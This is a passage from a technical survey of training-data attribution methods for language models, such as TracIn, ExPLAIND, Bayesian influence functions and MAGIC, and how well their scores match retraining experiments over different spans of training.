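Applying the same division to the OLMo 2 result would make the late copies look about eleven times as influential as the early ones. The early and late copies that Banaei and colleagues inserted had almost equal final effects, but the average learning rate was about eleven times as high for the early copies.

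The removal effect is what the final model would lose if the example had been absent. The divided score is how strongly the final model would respond per unit of learning rate at that step. The divided score is useful for studying how training erodes earlier updates, because it removes differences in learning rate, the most obvious reason for one update to be larger than another. The removal effect is the relevant measure for deciding when a behaviour was caused, because the model trained on each example at its scheduled learning rate.

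A rise in the divided score is also almost inevitable. With one weight and a constant gradient, the score is the product of the factors from later steps. An example used one step later has one fewer factor, so if every factor is between 0 and 1, the score rises with each step under any schedule. In a large network the score can move in other ways, because gradients change in size and direction. But the approximate Hessian never has negative curvature, so at ordinary step sizes later training cannot increase the difference in the weights caused by removing an example. Once gradients have settled down, the calculation should therefore produce a gradual rise, and only the steepness of that rise is very informative about the model.

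The experiments also measured influence on different things. Wang and colleagues used the loss on a broad validation set, while Banaei and colleagues used the likelihood of the inserted document itself. Nearly every later batch overlaps with what the model learned about general English from an early example, but far fewer overlap with the particular names and phrases of one document.

In the one-weight model, less overlap means lower curvature. With a curvature of 0.1 instead of 1, the removal effects become 0.376, 0.291, 0.198 and 0.1, so removing the earliest appearance now has the largest effect. Even within a single run, the best time to train on a document may therefore depend on whether the aim is to improve general predictions or to make the model remember that document.

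In one example, Wang and colleagues took a passage about a military video game from the Wikipedia articles in the training data and asked which training examples had most influenced GPT-2's predictions of it. After the second and third passes through the data, the passage itself ranked first, as expected. After the first pass, a different passage about the history of war ranked above it. They suggest that the video game passage had appeared in the low phase of that pass, so later training had reduced its influence.

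It would be surprising, though possible, for one related passage to teach GPT-2 more about the exact wording than the passage itself did. In OLMo 2, a document's own copy had thousands of times the average effect of one other paper from the same source. The ranking could instead come from the approximations in the score. Retraining GPT-2 twice, once without each passage, would show which had the larger effect.

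## Two other ways of assigning influence to times in training

Data value embedding estimates how training would have gone without an example, and the estimate gets less reliable as the run gets longer. One alternative uses only the real run and divides each change in the loss among the causes of that step's update. Another measures how strongly the model would respond to an example at successive checkpoints. Both methods give a score for each point in training, but neither score measures the effect of removing an example from a specific step.

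### Dividing one update exactly

The change in a text's loss over a whole run is the sum of the changes at each step, and methods differ in how they divide each step's change. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided it among the network's weights to find which ones helped or hurt learning. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) used a similar method to find sudden improvements that a smooth overall loss curve hides, such as learning when a clause continues with "to" or "from". TracIn, the method in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), divides each step's change among training examples instead.

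TracIn's division is approximate because the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has one weight w, the loss is w²/2, and an update moves the weight from 1 to 0.6. Multiplying the starting gradient of 1 by the movement of −0.4 gives a predicted change in loss of −0.4, but the actual change is −0.32. The gradient falls from 1 to 0.6 during the update, and multiplying its average, 0.8, by the movement gives exactly −0.32.

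*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to get an exact division among both weights and examples for models trained with AdamW. It computes the gradient at 100 points on the straight line between the old and new weights. The summed contributions then reproduced every prediction of three small networks, but with 10 points they reproduced only 75% of the predictions of a small transformer.

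An AdamW update has three parts: the gradients of the current batch, the momentum left over from earlier batches, and weight decay. For any text whose loss is of interest,

change in loss = −(average gradient of the text's loss during the step) · (batch part + momentum part + weight-decay part)

The batch part is a sum over the sequences in the batch, so each sequence gets its own share of the change. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin and another group of colleagues split each share further:

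share = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the averaged gradient, or how strongly the text's loss changes as the weights move. Update size is how far that part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if the update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the text's loss fastest, 0 if it leaves the loss unchanged, and −1 if it moves them in the opposite direction.

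The total is exact, but dividing it among training sequences involves a choice. Each sequence in a batch affects how much AdamW rescales the gradients and the training code clips them, which changes the size of the other sequences' updates. The accounting treats the rescaling and clipping as fixed, so it doesn't credit any sequence for its effect on them.

Momentum also makes it harder to assign an effect to a step. Late in training, with the common momentum setting of 0.9, a gradient makes only a tenth of its total contribution to the weights at its own step, and the rest through the momentum part of later updates. ExPLAIND can trace these later contributions back to the sequences they came from if every step is recorded, but not from occasional checkpoints alone.

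### Simulated exposures at saved checkpoints

Because nobody has a record of every step of a large pretraining run, Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. The contributions added up almost exactly to the simulated change in loss. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers, and after that the attention layers contributed more.

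The memorisation study applied the same shortcut to Pythia, mainly the model with 1 billion weights. A sequence counted as memorised if the final model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The researchers sampled 32 memorised sequences with more than five copies in the training data and 32 with five or fewer. They compared these with two control groups of the same size, made up of sequences that had similar numbers of copies but that the final model had not memorised.

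The loss on the often-repeated memorised sequences fell below that of the controls by step 256, and the loss on the rare ones by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, nearly twice the share in the controls. For much of this time the model was still learning basic grammar.

Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through training, so even a rare sequence with five copies had only about a 5% chance of having appeared by then. Most of the rare sequences' early advantage must therefore come from something other than memorisation, such as predictable wording or near-copies elsewhere in the data. Even among the often-repeated sequences, only those with several hundred copies were likely to have appeared by step 256. The early separation is good evidence that some texts are easier to memorise, but only weak evidence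 that the model had already memorised them.

To find out what an exposure would do at each stage of training, the researchers took 33 checkpoints between steps 0 and 130,000. At each checkpoint, they added the sampled sequences to a batch of 1,024 ordinary sequences from near the end of Pythia's data and computed a single update. They then calculated how much each part of the update would change the loss on each sampled sequence. This is an injection experiment that stops after one step, so it can compare the immediate effect of an exposure at many stages but doesn't produce a forgetting curve.

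For the often-repeated memorised sequences, the update from a sequence's own text had an average alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that sequence through most of training. The figure was about 0.25 for the rare memorised sequences and 0.18 for the controls. With plain gradient descent and a small step, all these values would be 1, because the update would follow the direction that reduces the sequence's own loss fastest. AdamW scales each weight's update separately, which turns the overall update away from that direction. The groups therefore differ largely in how far this scaling turns the update.

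That makes the missing optimizer states a serious limitation. Pythia's developers released the weights at each checkpoint but not AdamW's running averages. The researchers estimated the scaling from 256 other sequences, and calculated that this would change the updates by about 4%, or up to 10% with very uneven gradients. They could not reconstruct the momentum, so they left it out. The simulated update therefore includes only an exposure's immediate effect, and none of the momentum that the real model carried into that step.

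### Overwriting in common and rare texts

From step 256 onwards, updates from the ordinary sequences in the batch had a negative alignment with the often-repeated memorised sequences, and this alignment became more negative until the end of training. For the rare memorised sequences and both control groups, the alignment stayed around zero after the first few hundred steps. Weight decay also worked against the often-repeated sequences more than the rare ones. Most of this interference was in the lowest layers of the network.

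The researchers infer that other data continually overwrites the often-repeated sequences, so the model needs more copies to restore them. They also infer that the rare sequences occupy directions in the weights that other training hardly changes, so the model can retain them without repetition. This would explain why some texts need hundreds of copies and others only a few.

The result for common text is plausible, but the causation may partly run the other way. If a model predicts a text far better than it could from general knowledge of language alone, ordinary updates are more likely to make that prediction worse than better. The model has no such advantage to lose on text it never memorised, which could be why the repeated but unmemorised controls showed no overwriting.

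The result for rare text is much less certain, because the researchers didn't look up when each sequence occurred in training. At many checkpoints, the model had probably not yet trained on some of the rare sequences, so there was nothing to overwrite. They also chose sequences that the final model could reproduce, which excluded any rare text that other data had overwritten. Banaei and colleagues followed documents chosen by a coin flip, and those inserted early lost most of their gain. Measuring how such documents align with ordinary updates in the steps after their insertion would be a much better test of whether rare text avoids being overwritten.

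The groups are also small, with 128 sequences in total. At step 10,000, a linear classifier that used both the current loss and the components of the accounting identified memorised sequences with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone, a difference of eight sequences. The difference was larger in the 6.9-billion-weight model, where the accuracies were 88.3% and 77.3%.

The researchers tested one causal claim by setting to zero the weights in the final model whose simulated updates had done most to lower the loss on the memorised sequences. Removing about one weight in 50,000 stopped the model from reproducing any of the sequences and did little damage to its predictions on the controls. Even scores accumulated only up to step 2,000 identified a small set of weights whose removal worked, though the set had to be about ten times larger. This is strong evidence about where the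 model's ability to recite text is located. It doesn't show when the model learned the sequences, because the final model may need those weights to recall text it learned much later.

### Credit at a step and absence from the final model

Exact accounting gives each text credit for the change it causes when the model trains on it. Removing the text can have a very different effect, as the invented sentence about the Norrholm ferry shows. The table divides the rise in the log-likelihood of "Aske" from −6.0 to −4.4 nats, and compares the credit with the results of retraining:

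| Text | Credit (nats) | Lost from the final value if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence at step 1,000 | +2.0 | 0.1 |
| All text between the two sentences | −1.4 | 1.4 for the harbour pages alone |
| Sentence at step 9,000 | +1.2 | 1.0 |
| All text after the second sentence | −0.2 | Not tested |

The credits add up to exactly 1.6 nats, the whole rise. But the first sentence gets the most credit, although removing it would barely affect the final model. The method deducts the later forgetting from the credit of whatever text was in the batches when the forgetting occurred, not from the first sentence's credit. That text includes the harbour pages, whose removal would do the most damage.

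The two quantities differ in when they measure the loss and in whether they follow the update through later training:

credit = −(gradient of the text's loss during the step) · (the example's update)

removal effect ≈ −(gradient of the text's loss at the end) · (what later training leaves of that update)

If the model hadn't trained on the first sentence, it would have had less to forget and more to learn from the second. A record of the actual run can't show either change, however precisely it divides the loss.

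"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent", which introduced TracIn, argues for this kind of accounting partly because removing one of several near-copies may change nothing, even though the copies matter together. The credits for the copies add up to the total change, but they depend on the order of training. The first copy usually gets the most credit because the model has the most to learn from it, and a copy that arrives after the model has learned the text gets almost none.

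Eichin and colleagues say they didn't design their scores to predict the results of retraining, but they tested them for it. They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between a method's predicted effects of removing data and the effects observed on retraining. A perfect method scores 1 and chance is 0. On an image dataset, ExPLAIND scored 0.06, while TracIn and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, both scored 0.05. On handwritten digits, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and worse than TRAK, except in the test with the smallest removals, where it scored highest. These tests removed examples from whole runs, so they don't show how well the scores predict the effect of removing examples from single steps.

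*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a related measure, which scores an example by how much its update reduces the squared distance to the final weights. It finds that literature is more influential early in training, while scientific and technical text is more influential later. This measure has the same difficulty as the previous one, because an early update can move the model towards its final weights even if later data would have moved it there anyway. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to behaviour, as Speck and Shepard's diverging models showed.

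### Influence as a covariance of losses

A different approach estimates how the model would respond to an example at a given stage of training, whether or not the example occurs at that stage. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) does this with the Bayesian influence function, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) had adapted to single checkpoints of large networks.

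The calculation starts at a checkpoint and wanders around it. At each move, the program takes a small gradient step on training data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards the checkpoint. This produces hundreds or thousands of slightly different models. The program records each model's loss on two examples, A and B, and computes

influence of A on B = −covariance(loss on A, loss on B)

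A negative value means A helps the model with B. The random moves visit weights with a low total loss more often than weights with a high one. If A counted for slightly more in that total, the program would visit weights with a high loss on A less often. If those weights also tend to have a high loss on B, the average loss on B would fall. For a small change in how much A counts, the covariance gives the exact rate of that fall.

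An ordinary influence function requires the inverse of the Hessian, which usually doesn't exist for a large network and is hard to interpret before training has converged. The covariance avoids both problems, so it can have a different value at each checkpoint. But at any one checkpoint, like an ordinary influence function, it ignores when the model trained on an example. It also ignores whether the model has trained on the example yet. A peak at step 5,000 means the model is most responsive to the example then, not that an occurrence at that step had the most effect.

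### Why transitions should produce peaks

Lee and colleagues predict that influence peaks when a model switches from one way of solving a problem to another. Suppose that the sampled models fall into two groups, some still using the old solution and a share p using the new one. The covariance then has two parts:

covariance = average covariance within the groups + p(1 − p) × (difference in A's loss between the groups) × (difference in B's loss between the groups)

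The second part is zero if all the models use the same solution and largest when they are evenly divided, because p(1 − p) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. If the new solution lowers the loss on both A and B by 1, this part makes the influence more negative by 0.25 at an even split, so A appears more helpful. If it instead raises the loss on B by 1, A appears more harmful by the same amount. The influence can also change sign permanently, because the covariance among models using the new solution may differ from that among models using the old one.

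The prediction comes from a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a probability distribution over all possible weights shifts from one region to another. A real training run follows a single path, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two is the main gap in their theory. In practice, the sampler also stays near the checkpoint, so it can reveal such a peak only if it can reach both solutions.

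### Withholding "dog" for a hundred epochs

The first test of the prediction used a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The features form a hierarchy, and the network learns the broadest distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example helped the network learn the sparrow's features while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered this once it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

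Retraining the network from scratch without the dog gave similar curves for the difference in loss at each point. The researchers published the comparison using the sampler settings that agreed best with this retraining, so it somewhat overstates the agreement. A separate mathematical derivation for the same network gave curves of the same shape without the sampler, which makes the result considerably more convincing.

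They then withheld the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs, with the starting points of different runs spaced 200 epochs apart. For each run, they summed the difference in loss on another animal over those 100 epochs, compared with a run that kept the dog throughout. Withholding the dog raised the loss on the cat most around epoch 3,000, where the influence score was most negative, and lowered it most around epoch 6,000, where the score was highest. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected from the order of the hierarchy.

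This is a direct test of timing, and the score passed it. But Lee and colleagues measured the loss only while the dog was missing. After epoch 3,100 the network has almost 7,000 epochs left with all eight examples, and it is large enough to fit them exactly, so it would probably recover almost completely. A gap near the end might affect the finished network most, because there would be less time to recover from it.

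### What retraining has tested in language models

The evidence from language models is mostly observational. Lee and colleagues measured influence between kinds of token in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights. They were particularly interested in induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text, such as predicting B after "A B … A". Influence between tokens in such patterns began to strengthen around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then weakened. Earlier research found a similar course in the attention heads responsible for induction. Opening and closing brackets at first helped the model predict each other, but later made those predictions worse.

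None of these results involved removing data. The researchers also used correlations instead of covariances for the language models because correlations were more stable. A correlation measures how consistently two losses rise and fall together, but not by how much, so it may peak when the effect is not at its largest.

Their only retraining experiment on a language model gave some tokens extra weight instead of withholding them. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. The windows began at step 0 and at every thousandth step up to 5,000, and all runs had the same initial parameters and data order. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed around step 7,000. The two earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. The window at step 2,000 had little effect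 on their timing, and later windows made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. The extra weight helped while influence between induction tokens in the unmodified run was rapidly becoming more negative.

This is good evidence that the same emphasis can have opposite effects at different stages. But each window seems to have had only one run, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the windows with several seeds would show how much of the delay is due to timing. If the early disruption is real, thousands of later steps on text full of the same patterns didn't repair it, so briefly disrupting a skill might have a more lasting effect than briefly teaching a fact.

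Kreer and colleagues tested the covariance score itself against retraining. On a small image classifier it matched EK-FAC, a leading approximation to influence functions. For language they fine-tuned the 14-million-weight Pythia model on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia sequences, starting from step 45,000:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Plain similarity of gradients | 0.198 |
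| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 |

The Bayesian score did worst, even though 0.110 was its best result in a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. The test was also very short, with only eight training steps (half of the 4,096 sequences, in batches of 256). It compared which sequences mattered but not when, so it doesn't validate the peaks in the Pythia curves.

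### Which "when" each method answers

The methods compare different things, and they measure the loss at different times:

| Method | Comparison | When the loss is measured | Meaning of "when" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accounting | The model before and after an update | At that step | When the measure improved |
| Step-specific removal effect | Runs with and without one example at one step | At the end of training | Which single step the final model depends on most |
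| Bayesian influence function | Nearby models, with slightly more weight on an example | At that checkpoint | When the model is most responsive |
| Withheld span in the toy network | Runs with and without an example for 100 epochs | During the span | When absence does the most immediate damage |

Exact accounting adds a good deal to the first meaning, because it identifies which data improved the measure and which made it worse. A peak in the Bayesian influence function is closest to the third meaning, since it marks a stage at which withholding an example should matter. The fit isn't exact, because the third meaning concerns the final model.

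The researchers could answer that question in the toy experiment by restoring the dog, continuing each run to the end and comparing the finished networks. This would take about fifty short runs. The equivalent for a language model is to remove the relevant text from a different span in each run and train to the end. Either score could help to choose which spans to try first, but a search guided by credit alone could easily miss text like the harbour pages.

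## Checking trajectory attribution by retraining: MAGIC on short and long spans

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a method for predicting what would happen if some of the training data were missing, which exact accounting and the covariance score don't set out to do. The method avoids most of the approximations behind data value embedding. Over a few hundred steps, its predictions can match the results of retraining almost perfectly, but on a full pretraining run of a small language model, they did little better than chance.

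### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC gives each training example a weight that multiplies its loss. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. If the starting point and the data order stay the same, the final test loss depends only on these weights, so it has a derivative with respect to each of them. The prediction is

predicted change in test loss = −(sum of the derivatives for the removed examples)

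The program calculates the derivatives with a backward pass like the one Hara and colleagues used for plain SGD. MAGIC extends the pass to other optimizers such as AdamW by following the optimizer's running averages as well as the model's weights. Unlike data value embedding, MAGIC uses the exact curvature and all the model's weights. An example's score is the sum of its derivatives over all the steps where it appeared.

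The backward pass uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an earlier paper by Engstrom, Ilyas and others. The algorithm saves only a few states and recomputes the rest as needed.

Attributing a single test loss still takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each additional test loss needs its own backward pass. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share passes between test losses. When they used 100 passes for 500 test losses, agreement with retraining fell from 0.995 to 0.55.

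The derivative is exact, but it describes only a tiny change in an example's weight. The prediction extrapolates linearly from there to a weight of 0, so it can miss the joint effect of near-copies.

The derivative must also be well behaved, which standard AdamW doesn't guarantee. AdamW divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant under the root. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that they could start the attribution after a few hundred training steps, when the problem has usually gone, but the data from those first steps then gets no score.

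### The linear datamodeling score, worked through

Suppose that a method predicts that removing example A would raise the test loss by 0.05, B by 0.03 and C by 0.01, and that removing D would lower it by 0.02. To check this, researchers remove several pairs of examples, retrain without each pair and compare:

| Removed | Predicted change in loss | Change after retraining | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
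|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.08 | +0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | +0.04 | +0.06 | 2 | 3 |
| A and D | +0.03 | +0.07 | 3 | 2 |
| C and D | −0.01 | +0.01 | 4 | 4 |

With n removals and d for the difference between the two ranks, the score is

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × 2 / 60 = 0.8

The LDS depends only on the order of the changes, so the score is high even though the method underestimated the first change by more than half and got the sign of the last one wrong. Real tests use dozens or hundreds of random removals, usually of 1% of the data, and average the score over several test losses.

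Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing 1% of the data. It reached an LDS of 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods scored at most about 0.25 on the first and did no better than chance on the second. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size. Larger removals are harder to predict, as expected from a linear estimate. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a similar image classifier, the score fell from 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed to 0.78 when 5% was removed.

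In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) wrote an independent open-source version of MAGIC and repeated the test on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.98, and EK-FAC, the influence-function method, scored 0.26. SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each, scored 0.39. MAGIC's accuracy on fine-tuning runs of this length is therefore well established.

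### Arithmetic from scratch

Pretraining is a harder test because the model changes much more. *MathaMAGICal* used Quirke and colleagues' software on GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million weights, which learned arithmetic from scratch. The larger model's data was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, verbal procedures, code traces and single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176".

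The arithmetic training data included problems that involve multiplying and then adding, but none that involve adding and then multiplying. The researchers tested the models on 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The larger model solved all 200 a third of the way through training, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

The researchers took four checkpoints from around the time the larger model acquired the skill. From each they trained for 100 more steps on new data and attributed the loss on eight test problems to the blocks of text used in those steps. They then removed a random 1% of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, 48 times for each span:

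| Checkpoint | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Typical effect of a removal on the loss | Effect as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,510 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.00027 | 0.08% |
| Step 2,114 | 17 | 0.863 | 0.00023 | 0.22% |
| Step 2,718 | 89 | 0.992 | 0.00008 | 1.14% |
| Step 4,530 | 174 | 0.991 | 0.000006 | 1.11% |

A method that compares gradients only at the starting checkpoint takes much less compute, but it scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two spans at this model size and about zero on four at the smaller size. Its ratings hardly agreed with retraining, although they looked reasonable, with arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. Following the updates evidently matters even over 100 steps.

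The last two columns show that influence is hard to compare between periods, because the period when data appears to matter most depends on the measure. In absolute terms, removing 1% of the data had about 44 times as much effect in the first span as in the last. Relative to the remaining loss, the effect was more than ten times larger in the last span.

These spans also differ from the run that produced the final model, which used 64 rows per batch. The spans used 512 rows per batch and a constant learning rate. In the 86-million-weight model, a span with 64 rows per batch scored only 0.08. The high scores therefore apply to side branches that start from the real checkpoints, and attribution for the original updates might be much less accurate.

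### Longer spans

In the smaller model, 25-step spans with 512 rows per batch scored between 0.90 and 0.99. With 256 rows per batch, 100-step spans scored between 0.57 and 0.94, a 200-step span scored 0.28 and a 400-step span scored −0.08. The best results came from spans that were shorter and also had larger batches, so the low score at 400 steps doesn't show how much span length alone matters. The researchers decline to name either factor as the main cause, and they did not run a 100-step span with 512 rows per batch, which would help to separate the two.

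Comparing the three span lengths at 256 rows still suggests that length matters, but longer spans also include more blocks or more passes over them, so the number of steps isn't the only difference.

Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed, meaning they became too large for the computer to represent. The gradient that the program carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, doubling every 140 to 175 steps. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of between 10⁵³ and 10⁶⁶ over the whole run, and the largest number the usual 32-bit format can represent is about 3 × 10³⁸.

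Growth this fast can't describe the effect of actually removing a block. In Speck and Shepard's models, the distance between the weights of two runs that differed in one row grew about 170-fold over about 9,300 steps. At 0.45% per step, it would have grown about 10¹⁸-fold. The models and training set-ups differ, but the distance probably grew less because a real gap stops growing exponentially once it is no longer tiny. The derivative describes only an infinitely small gap, so its predictions would probably be useless even if the calculation didn't overflow.

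Data value embedding rules out such growth at ordinary step sizes, so the two methods can disagree about whether early data has far more or far less influence than late data.

To avoid overflow, the researchers repeated the run and shrank the backward gradient whenever it exceeded a limit. All the scores were then finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one random seed and 0.168 for another. Each value comes from just 12 removals, and together they are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. This range excludes the accuracy seen on short spans, but the scores may still contain some information.

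Clipping also makes it harder to study timing. Each time the program shrinks the gradient, it shrinks the scores for every earlier step, so scores from different steps are no longer on the same scale, though examples within a step keep their order. Undoing the clipping would bring the overflow back.

### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues studied errors in trajectory attribution, using data value embedding and their own extension of it. They distinguish errors that come from a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, from approximations within the formula, and from numerical noise. The noise was small in their tests.

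The most important mismatch was treating AdamW as SGD, which their AdamW formula corrects. On a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits at a learning rate of 0.0001, the correction raised the correlation with retraining from 0.12 to 0.51. They report relative gains of 10% to over 300%, but a large relative gain can make a weak method look better than it is. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same network's correlation rose sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be of much use.

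They also ran the comparison in reverse, on another small network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. The SGD formula reached 0.71 and the AdamW formula 0.05, so the benefit comes from using the formula that matches the optimizer.

After this correction, the error depended mainly on the learning rate and on how much training followed the removal. The two factors reinforce each other, as these correlations for the corrected formula on GPT-2 show. The step counts follow from the number of examples, the batch size and the three passes through the data:

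| Peak learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.00005 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

At the highest rate, doubling the length of training halved the correlation. At the lowest it made almost no difference.

Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the straight-line estimate. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because MAGIC also uses a straight-line estimate and scored 0.98 in Quirke and colleagues' test on GPT-2, over about 288 steps and with a peak learning rate eight times the highest in this table. The two tests differ in what they remove and in how they smooth AdamW. But Deng and colleagues also approximate the curvature and keep only a small sample of the model's weights, and these shortcuts probably account for much of the error. Their analysis did not include MAGIC. Running both methods on the same removals would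 show how much error the shortcuts add.

Their results on choosing training data are consistent with the short-span results. They scored candidate examples by their predicted effect a few steps ahead and kept the best ones. In four settings, these short-range scores worked as well as or better than scores for the whole run. In a small network, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001, and 25, the longest they tried, at 0.0001.

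### What carries over to another run

Even accurate scores may apply to only one run. *MathaMAGICal* scored the same blocks in four spans that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant under AdamW's square root. The resulting rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), as were rankings from different random seeds (0.00 to 0.08).

This is consistent with the high LDS, because the retraining tests kept the starting checkpoint and the data order the same. Ilyas and Engstrom define their task as predicting how one specific model would have turned out. They suggest averaging the scores over many runs to predict the result of retraining with reshuffled data. With correlations this low, that would take many runs. If two runs correlate at 0.05 and their differences are independent, an average over 76 runs would correlate at only 0.8 with an average over another 76.

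Patterns across the formats did carry over. Worked examples and single facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks at more than twice the rate expected from their share of the data. They were almost equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, so this pattern identifies data the model is sensitive to but doesn't show that the data helps overall. Each format's average score was small and changed sign between spans.

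To measure the overall benefit, the researchers continued training from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, leaving out one format at a time. Each run dropped 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and made eight passes through the rest:

| Removed | Test problems solved, mean of three runs | Frequency among the most helpful 5%, relative to share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Single facts | 126 | 2.14 |
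| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 | 1.21 |
| Random blocks | 148 | Not applicable |
| Web text | 163 | 0.16 |

Without worked examples, the model showed no learning on the test and could no longer solve the 17 problems it had solved before. This is partly because the test problems use the same layout as the worked examples. Models trained on this arithmetic solved up to 99% of problems in a familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English, so a score of 0 may mean the model had lost the layout rather than the arithmetic. The gain from removing web text is also hard to interpret, because removing it raised arithmetic's share of the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

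The four arithmetic formats have the same order in both columns. With four formats, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24, but the smaller model gave the same order, which makes chance less likely. However, the near-zero average score for worked examples did not predict how damaging it would be to remove all of them. Like the invented harbour pages, they mattered far more together than single removals suggest.

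*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues from this kind of evidence that a ranking of documents is of little use outside the run it came from, whereas a property of the data can be tested in other runs. Matlin also worked on the arithmetic experiments. The paper cites a study by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output, in which removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Reducing the influence of particular tokens worked much better, and tokens chosen with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters. All of these models were trained on the same corpus, so it is still unknown whether the property holds for other text.

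### Hundreds of steps against thousands

The tests cover much shorter stretches of training than the forgetting curves do:

| Test | Steps | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, Llama fine-tuning, AdamW formula | 64 | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| *MathaMAGICal*, larger model | 100 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Quirke and colleagues, GPT-2 fine-tuning | 288 | 0.98 |
| *MathaMAGICal*, smaller model, 256 rows | 400 | −0.08 |
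| Ilyas and Engstrom, image classifier | 600 | 0.96 |
| *MathaMAGICal*, smaller model, full run, clipped | 30,518 | 0.17 to 0.22 |

There is no single number of steps at which the method stops working. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already stabilized, which probably makes it easier to follow than early pretraining. In pretraining, the longest spans with good agreement are 100 steps. By contrast, Banaei and colleagues found that up to 21% of the peak gain from early documents remained at the end of a 23,852-update stage.

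The gap is a little smaller when measured by summed learning rate. The learning rates sum to about 0.02 over a 100-step span in the arithmetic experiments and about 0.89 over the OLMo 2 stage. These sums may not be directly comparable between models of such different sizes, but a factor of 45 is large enough to allow for that.

Joining short spans together could show which data was helping at each stage, because each span attributes the loss at its own end, but it couldn't show how much of that help survived to the final model. To calculate that, the program would have to carry the gradient back through all the spans, which is the full-run calculation that failed.

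Attribution over a span also leaves out the effect of any training before the starting checkpoint. In one comparison, the researchers pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The code model solved 130 test problems and the web-text model solved 26. MAGIC scored above 0.99 on spans within both arithmetic phases, but those scores don't measure the effect of the earlier training, which accounted for most of the difference.

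Even within 100 steps, the retraining tests provide little evidence about timing. Each block appeared twice in a span and its score combined both appearances, so removing it tested their joint effect. The removals were also spread at random over the span. If the average effect of a block changes only slightly from step to step, an error in estimating that trend would hardly lower the LDS. Deng and colleagues tested timing more directly by removing data from single steps, but their runs on language models lasted at most 96 steps.

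Researchers could extend the test by injecting a group of probe facts at a known step, training a control run without them, and measuring the real effect 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 steps later, using held-out probes to correct for drift. They could then calculate the effect that MAGIC predicts at each distance. The point where the predicted and measured forgetting curves diverge would show how far back the method can be trusted for that model and learning-rate schedule.
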